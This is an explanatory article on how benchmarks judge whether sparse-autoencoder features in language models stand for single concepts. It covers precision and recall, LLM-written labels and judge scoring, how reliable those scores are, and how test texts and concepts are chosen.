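# Benchmarks for judging whether language model features stand for single concepts, and how their concept sets are chosen

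## What does it mean for a feature to stand for a single concept?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers studying language models this way usually begin by breaking a model's internal activity into units, or features, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. A feature that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a feature that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. Someone who monitors a model by watching its "deception" feature, or who turns that feature down to change what the model does, relies on the name being right. Researchers use benchmarks for monosemanticity to check this quantitatively. The benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because researchers have used "monosemanticity" for at least four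 different properties.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers, each number is the output of a single hidden unit, or neuron, and it would be convenient if each neuron detected one thing.

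Individual neurons in a language model mostly do not stand for single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in a tiny network trained to squeeze five artificial input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each property was rare, it began to store the others as well, in directions that were no longer at right angles.

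Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three properties are each assigned a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1, and a readout along either of the others gives −½, which is interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the interference, so the property is recovered exactly even though three properties share two dimensions. But if all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activations look the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore causes little error only when the properties seldom occur together.

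A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts at right angles, each on its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although the two directions are still at right angles. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only the first situation, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, training will tend to produce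 it even without superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron picks out, one can try to find the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Its units are latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and their equations are a good standard form. Let $x$ be the activations of one token. An encoder decides how strongly each latent $i$ fires:

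$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a direction that the encoder has learned for the latent and $b_i$ is a constant that acts as a threshold. A decoder then rebuilds the activations. Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction adds these up in proportion to how strongly the latents fire, on top of a fixed offset $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

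Training adjusts all of these quantities so as to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. (The length $\|d_i\|$ is there to close a loophole. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ small and every $d_i$ long, with no change in the reconstruction.)

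Researchers usually report L0, the number of latents active on an input, as an average over tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all with an average L0 below 300. Some designs fix the number directly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Top-K autoencoder, in which only the $k$ highest-scoring latents can fire on a token and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. A latent in such a dictionary can fail to fire on a good example of its concept because $k$ others scored higher.

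The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, but has no term for whether each part stands for a single concept. The idea that the parts will be monosemantic is a conjecture about how models store information, and it has to be tested after training.

### Four readings of "monosemantic"

In the most ordinary sense, a feature stands for a single concept if it fires only on that concept. Precision measures this as the share of a feature's firings on which the concept is present; Bricken and colleagues call it specificity. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. They focus mostly on this property because polysemanticity typically means firing on clearly unrelated things, which high precision rules out. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) has a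 similar score that doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. It takes the examples on which a unit fires and finds the largest share that a single interpretation can explain.

Even this simple reading leaves open what counts as firing. Only 25% of tokens are Arabic when the Arabic latent is barely active, but 98% are when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's output. That is reasonable, but the same feature can still have quite different precisions depending on the activation threshold.

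A stricter user might also want the feature to fire on every occurrence of the concept. The share of occurrences on which it fires is called recall, or sensitivity. The Arabic latent does less well on recall. In the examples that Bricken and colleagues sampled, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what a firing means, but it is a defect if the latent is used to monitor for Arabic, because the monitor would miss the definite article. Recall is also harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues explain that measuring it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept, and that a feature may stand for something narrower than its description suggests, in which case it will not fire on some text that fits the description. As a basic check, they took the opening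 sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and their latent for the bridge was the most active one on each.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, consider how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. They argue that a neuron which fires for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activation levels differ clearly between them. For example, if a neuron's activation is near 2 on sports news and near 9 on business news, you can tell the two topics apart by its level but not by whether it fires. Their score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the neuron's activation distributions under each of $k$ concepts, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The score is the square root of this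 divergence divided by the square root of $\log_2 k$, and it runs from 0, where the distributions are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. This is a broad definition of "monosemantic", since the news neuron would score close to 1 even though most people would say it stands for two concepts.

The last reading applies to the whole dictionary and requires features and concepts to match one to one. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split this into two requirements, that each feature represents one concept and that each concept has one feature. They reserve "monosemanticity" for the first, which is a property of single features, and call the second non-redundancy. The one-to-one match can fail when several latents duplicate one another, or through feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several narrower latents.

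A latent can easily satisfy one of these readings and fail another. For the concept "dog", a latent that fires only on spaniels has perfect precision but poor recall, while one that fires on every animal has perfect recall but poor precision. A latent that fires weakly on dogs and strongly on tax law separates the two by activation level but has poor precision for "dog". If two latents both fire on every mention of a dog and on nothing else, each has perfect precision and recall, but the dictionary as a whole fails the one-to-one test.

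Real dictionaries seem to fail that test most of the time. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using the first letter of a token as the concept. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that still fired on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. That latent came close to matching the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were too broad. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to track a coherent but different concept, something like "a b near the start".

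### A worked count

Suppose a test set has 100,000 tokens and the concept is present in 100 of them. A feature fires on 80 of those 100, and also on 120 tokens where the concept is absent. It has fired 200 times in all, so its precision is 80/200, or 0.40. Its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Benchmarks often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.80}{0.40 + 0.80} \approx 0.53$$

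The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than the ordinary average (0.60 here) is, so excellent recall cannot make up for terrible precision. Plain accuracy would be useless here because a feature that never fired would be 99.90% accurate, while this one, which is wrong on 140 of 100,000 tokens, is 99.86% accurate.

F1 is 0.53 regardless of what the 120 false alarms are. If the concept is "dog" and all 120 are wolves and foxes, the feature probably stands for a single concept and is slightly misnamed. If they are recipes, German verbs and phone numbers, the feature is polysemantic.

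Some benchmarks instead rank tokens by activation and report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a feature is more active on a random token with the concept than on a random token without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUROC needs no firing threshold, but it can be high despite many false alarms when the concept is rare. The feature above, treated as simply on or off, has an AUROC of about 0.90 because its 120 false alarms are a small fraction of the 99,900 tokens without the concept.

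### Nobody has the list

These calculations require knowing which concepts there are and where each one occurs, which is possible in an artificial setting. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on 512 input properties they had defined, so they could present each property alone and record every neuron's response. They scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 properties. For example, a neuron that responds at 9 to one property, at 1 to another and at 0 to the rest scores 0.9. They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

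Nobody can compute that sum for a language model because, as Zhang and Wang note, nobody can exhaustively observe the full set of concepts or its relation to the features. Researchers don't even agree on what would go on the list of concepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and were wary of committing to any of them. Four years later, Zhang and colleagues still find no precise definition of "concept" in the literature, and propose to treat a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. They accept the odd consequence that the set of inputs on which a feature fires is then also a concept, so a feature is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. That may be right, but people who monitor or edit a model need descriptions that people can understand. The human vocabulary is therefore the one that matters to them, and any score they use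 will depend on which concepts somebody chose to list.

Benchmarks work around the missing list in two ways. A feature-first benchmark starts from a feature and looks for its concept. A person or, more usually now, a language model studies texts on which the feature fires, proposes a label in words, and then tests whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new texts. Bricken and colleagues did part of this by eye. This approach can be applied to any feature, but a bad result may be due to a poor label rather than the feature. A concept-first benchmark starts from a concept for which labelled examples already exist, such as nouns or business news, and looks for the feature that matches it best. The labelled examples provide a fixed reference for measuring precision and recall. However, the benchmark covers only concepts that somebody thought to label, so a feature that stands for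 a single concept outside that set gets no credit.

The feature that best matches a concept may itself be better described by a different concept. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of overlapping clusters, where each cluster is a concept. For each concept, they found the latent, or group of latents firing together, that matched it best, and then checked which concept best described that latent or group. Some concepts were broad, in that the latents active on all of their examples were also active on all of another concept's examples. For these, the second step led to a different concept 83% of the time with ordinary ReLU autoencoders and 80% of the time with Top-K ones. For concepts that lay inside another's region and contained no other concept, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%.

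## How is a label written from a feature's own activity, and how is it scored?

A large dictionary has too many latents to label by hand, so feature-first benchmarks usually split the work between two language models. One model, the explainer, writes a label for each feature. The other, the judge, uses the label to predict where the feature fires, and the feature scores higher when those predictions are more accurate. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2.

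### Writing the label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded every latent's activations. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on this text, so there was nothing to base their labels on. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

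For each feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta) then received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed afterwards. Labelling a million features at these settings costs about $200. Because the excerpts are short, Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for features that track something across a longer stretch of text.

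The label also depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. From only the strongest firings, it tends to write a concise, specific label that doesn't fit the weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labeled features from their strongest examples, which were mainly in one or a few languages, but tested the labels on weaker firings too. The labels missed many of those, which lowered their recall. Drawing excerpts evenly from every tenth of the activation distribution can instead make the label too broad to mean much.

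### Predicting activity from the label

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The judge reads the label and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

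The bars denote averages over tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. To save money, researchers usually run it on a mixture of random excerpts and those where the feature fires most strongly, which biases the score towards strong firings. Paulo and colleagues also think simulation measures the wrong thing. A typical feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts, so they argue that predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, and they propose several ways to test it.

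In detection, the judge reads the label and a set of excerpts, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. This takes little enough compute that the test can include weak firings and many excerpts where the feature doesn't fire, so it is sensitive to both precision and recall. But the judge doesn't have to identify which token the feature fires on, so a label that describes the right kind of text but the wrong word can still score well.

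In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Of the tests that need less compute than simulation, fuzzing is the most similar to it. Its weakness is the opposite of detection's, because a label that is too broad can still score well. For example, a latent might fire on the word "the" only in weather reports but be labelled "the word 'the'". This label does well in fuzzing, because the judge accepts marks on "the" and rejects marks elsewhere. It does badly in detection, because nearly every English excerpt contains "the" and the label gives the judge no reason to rule any of them out. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

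They also tried two tests that need no explicit verdict from a judge. One measures how much a label helps a language model predict an excerpt's text, on the assumption that a good label should help more when the feature fires. The other converts labels and excerpts into vectors with an encoder, a network that gives similar texts similar vectors, and uses the label as a search query. Both are scored by AUROC. The vector method is the fastest, and the text-prediction method agreed least with the other scores.

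Detection has become a common way to score labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a version of it. A judge reads a label and a few shuffled excerpts, then picks the excerpts on which the latent should fire. The score is the judge's accuracy.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a rubric for rating how well a feature's description matched text on which the feature had fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). They called this score specificity, which is a graded form of precision. Because Claude rated only text on which the feature had fired, the scores can't show where the feature missed the concept.

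### One label, two concepts

All of these scores measure whether a label predicts a feature's activity, which is different from whether the feature stands for a single concept.

A label can score well even if it lists unrelated concepts. For example, a latent might fire on academic citations and on Korean text, two of the things that activate the polysemantic neuron described by Bricken and colleagues. An explainer that sees examples of both can write "academic citations or Korean text". A judge using that label would predict every firing, so the latent would get a perfect score. Real labels often contain an "or" too. Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a latent that fires on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label covers prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return, a reversal or a shift, in position, state or context. This is arguably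 a single concept with a long name, but a list of unrelated things could score just as high, so someone has to read the label to tell the difference.

The explainer may also describe only one of the concepts. Suppose that 70% of the excerpts where the latent fires are citations and 30% are Korean, and that the label is just "academic citations". A judge then uses the label to classify 50 excerpts where the latent fires and 50 where it doesn't. If the second group contains no citations, the judge gets all 50 of them right, plus the 35 citations in the first group, and misses only the 15 Korean excerpts, for an accuracy of 0.85. The median accuracy in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which the paper takes to show that its features are interpretable. So a latent that stands for two concepts can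 score higher than a typical latent. If the test uses only the strongest firings and those are all citations, the score rises to 1.00 because the test includes no Korean text.

One response is to write several labels for each feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that works as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of the feature's activations. This gives more variety than taking the 1,000 strongest.
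2. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, and group the vectors into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, and have it write one label per cluster.
4. Convert the five labels into vectors $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and take the average cosine similarity over the ten pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

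If the feature stands for one concept, the five labels should have much the same meaning and the average should be high. A low average suggests a polysemantic feature. For example, OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test whether the extra labels describe the neurons better, the researchers generated new texts about each labelled concept and checked whether the neuron was more active on them than on ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels had an average AUROC of 0.85, against 0.64 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues. However, picking the best of five raises the score by itself. The best of five averaged 0.65 even when the researchers gave each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons. The average over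 all five correct labels was also only 0.65, so many of them describe texts that hardly activate the neuron. This weakens the claim that the neuron responds to all the concepts on its list.

The five labels for a latent can also be similar without being accurate. Of the four models tested, the Gemma autoencoder had the most similar labels, so its latents counted as the most monosemantic. Yet the best label for each latent had an average AUROC of only 0.54, and the average over all five labels was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

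Errors in the other direction seem likely too. PRISM groups excerpts by what the whole passage is about, so a latent for the word "not" could end up with one cluster of legal text and another of sports reports. If the labels mention those settings, they will look dissimilar, and the latent will look polysemantic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that the language model put more context into its labels than a person did. In the same comparison, the person's ratings of polysemanticity correlated highly with the automatic score, but that person was a co-author and rated only six features.

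### Good features with bad labels

A low score is no more conclusive than a high one, because the label may be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and automatically written labels for them. For features that the model had not seen in training, a judge then rated how similar each new label was to the Neuronpedia one.

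A person reviewed 100 cases with a similarity rating of zero. In 43.5% of them, the original label was ambiguous or wrong. The judge was mistaken in another 11%, and 18% involved features that fire too rarely to describe well. The new label itself was the problem in only about 27%. In one case where the original label was wrong, the feature fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia describes it as technical terms related to computation, while the new label correctly mentions comparisons and contrasts.

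These 100 cases are disagreements between two labels, so the error rate of Neuronpedia labels in general is presumably much lower than 43.5%. The zeros did not come from a failed prediction of activity, but Li and colleagues also ran simulation, in which the original labels averaged 0.43 and the new ones 0.45. The features were the same, so this small difference comes entirely from the labels.

Some features are hard to label from the texts that activate them but easy to label from their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that, when active, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6. A benchmark that uses only inputs would rate this latent poorly.

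### How repeatable are the scores?

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one design of autoencoder gives more interpretable features than another. The argument works only if the scores depend more on the features than on incidental choices in the pipeline. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied four things one at a time:

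- the collection of texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the random draw of activating examples from one collection
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label, by paraphrasing it

They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a judge rates how well each text fits the concept, and the score is high if the feature is most active on the texts with the highest ratings.

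Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score when the pipeline changes. A value near 1 means features keep their scores. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero, which in practice means no consistency. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

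| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The second row is the most worrying because every value is poor even though only the sampled examples change. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing is slightly more consistent across draws, but it is the only score that is also unreliable when the label is just reworded.

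Changing the text collection is a less clear-cut test, because a feature for programming errors should score differently on Wikipedia and GitHub. But the scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, and specialised features can't easily explain that because both collections are general.

The coefficient can be low even when the scores are fairly precise, because $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ would be small if all the features in the sample were about equally interpretable. Averages over many features were also steadier than individual scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. Still, anyone who uses a single run to pick out the most interpretable features is mostly picking at random.

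Comparisons between autoencoders are also unreliable. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The design mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the text collection accounted for 50%. When van der Ben and colleagues held the pipeline fixed and compared three designs on Pythia, the largest gap between any two was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation. The gap between the same two designs was 0.01 on fuzzing. It is therefore hard to conclude anything from one paper reporting a higher score than another unless both used the same pipeline and averaged over several draws.

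The study was limited to one judge, one layer of each model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition, and its variance shares are approximate. Changing the judge would add further variation, so the true instability could well be larger.

### Scoring without a label

Because labels cause so much trouble, some researchers leave them out. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one such method, intruder detection. A judge sees several excerpts on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. With four firing excerpts and one intruder, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the judge does much better, the firing excerpts must have something recognisable in common, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

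A polysemantic latent can also pass this test. Suppose two of the firing excerpts are citations, two are in Korean, and the intruder is a recipe. The recipe is the only excerpt that doesn't resemble another, so a sensible judge will choose it. The test is harder to pass when a latent responds to many unrelated things, because then none of the excerpts resemble each other.

Two further scores don't need a judge at all. Both come from work on images. The MonoSemanticity score is due to Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. A separate image encoder turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n$ for image $n$.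 The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, where a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

(The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. The researchers can't have used that formula, since a feature that is silent on most images would then score close to 0, and they report scores up to 1.00.) For example, suppose a feature fires at full strength on two parrots and a ruler and is silent on everything else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37.

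To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of features, with each feature represented by the 16 images that most activated it. They asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score on 79% of pairs. Agreement rose from 56% when the two features' scores were within 0.1 of each other to over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. This is good evidence that the score captures visual similarity, but weaker evidence about concepts, because people were asked about similarity.

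The score depends heavily on the encoder. Pach and colleagues scored ordinary neurons in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The neurons averaged 0.01 when the encoder was DINOv2 and 0.48 when it was a smaller version of CLIP. Autoencoder latents averaged between 0.03 and 0.23 with DINOv2 and between 0.52 and 0.63 with the smaller CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, explain that scores differ because some encoders place all images in roughly the same direction. Two random images had an average similarity of 0.52 in the CLIP model they tested, against 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. A CLIP-based score of 0.5 may therefore mean only that the feature fires on unrelated images.

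Their alternative, the Tversky score, uses the autoencoder itself in place of an outside encoder. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents that are active on image $n$, where "active" means above that latent's average activation in training. Two images are similar if they activate many of the same latents. The score of latent $k$ is the average of this overlap over pairs of images in $A_k$, the set on which $k$ is active:

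$$s_k = \operatorname*{average}_{n,m \in A_k} \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

If two images activate ten latents each and share four, there are 16 different latents between them and the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. (Tversky's general formula can weight the unshared latents of each image separately. Filus and Pokuciński give all of them full weight, which reduces it to this simple ratio.)

The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores mostly rank latents alike on autoencoders for DINOv3, an encoder that barely inflates similarity. Their rank correlation is above 0.75 in 16 of these 18 autoencoders, but for CLIP it ranges from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also trained a classifier on the latents and deleted the most important latent for each class. Autoencoders with a higher average Tversky score lost more accuracy on that class, with a correlation of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and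 0.72 for BLIP2, another model of images and text. For the MonoSemanticity score, the correlation was slightly higher for DINOv3 (0.88) and BLIP2 (0.82) and slightly lower for CLIP (0.72). Sparsity may explain some of this, since autoencoders that allow few active latents tended both to have higher Tversky scores and to lose more accuracy.

The basic objection to both scores is that similarity between inputs is not a reliable sign of a shared concept. A latent for the colour red would score badly, even though it stands for one concept, because it fires on images as different as fire engines, strawberries and sunsets. A latent that responds to two concepts, bees and flowers, could score well because they often appear in the same picture. The Tversky score relies on this kind of co-occurrence. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for birds' wings to score well because beaks and feathers usually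 appear with them, and they recommend the score mainly for natural images, where such context is common.

The objection is probably more serious for language. Pach and colleagues note that an image can activate a feature on its own, while a word usually needs context to have a clear meaning, and they leave a version for text to future work. A latent for the word "not" would fire in contracts, recipes and love letters, which most encoders would place far apart no matter how reliably the latent fired on the word.

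## Which texts and which features should be tested?

### Top-activating examples

People can misjudge a feature's concept when they infer it from what the texts on which it fires most strongly have in common, which is how most people interpret features. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model from Google. They took one coordinate (a single number) of BERT's activations and looked at the sentences that gave it the highest values in three text collections. The sentences from each collection suggested a clear description, but the three descriptions were incompatible.

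The same effect appeared for linear combinations of activations, which are directions that mix several coordinates, so studying directions instead of single coordinates does not remove the problem. A shared theme in a feature's top examples is weak evidence that the feature stands for that theme alone.

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrow range of English sentences in an ordinary text collection. Roughly, if similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another, and the collection determines which sentences those are. They advise testing a description on several collections.

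The problem should be milder for a latent that fires on few tokens, because its top examples make up more of its firings. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a frequently firing latent whose label depends on where the examples come from. Given five firing examples from the same context, a language model wrote specific labels, such as references to violence, death or controversial events. Given five from different contexts, it wrote vague ones, such as discussion of a specific named thing within a broader category. The paper suggests that the latent may track whatever the passage is about. If so, the specific labels described the passages rather than the latent.

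Comparing labels does not reliably catch this. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels written from different text collections stayed similar by automatic measures even when their scores changed a lot. Researchers also still rely on strong activations. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, a judge uses snippets that activate a feature to decide whether it is monosemantic, and treats the span with the highest activation as the primary evidence.

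### Weak firings and missed cases

Even when the top examples suggest the right concept, they don't show whether the feature's weaker firings fit it, or whether the feature fires on other texts that have the concept. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature, found by Bills and colleagues, that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it fits every firing, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

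(The paper calls this good recall and poor precision, because it treats the label as a prediction of the feature. If the feature is treated as a detector of the concept, the two swap.)

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make the same objection to studies of image models, in which people usually rate how well a label fits the images that most activate a neuron. They instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence across all images. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 per neuron and label, so they check a sample that favours informative images, where the neuron's activation and a cheap model's estimate of the concept's presence are both far from average. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each image $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability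 of being picked under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ is its probability under theirs. This method needs about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

The crowd workers in the study were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 but wrongly mark about 6,500 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is, which cuts the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five. With both changes, their full study cost $720 instead of $108,000.

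In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test language model latents directly for missed cases. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts on which a latent fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, and ask for ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. The method uses no labels, so a bad label can't lower the score.

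Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of about 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. They describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the group, so a well-scored latent usually did fire on similar text. The weak correlation between interpretability and sensitivity scores (0.24) may be more important, because it means one score can't replace the other.

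Poor text generation does not seem to explain the cases where a latent fails to activate. In a blind comparison, annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. This is good evidence that the generated texts match the concept a person would see in the examples. However, a latent may track some detail that people overlook, in which case it is narrower than its examples suggest and is correct not to activate.

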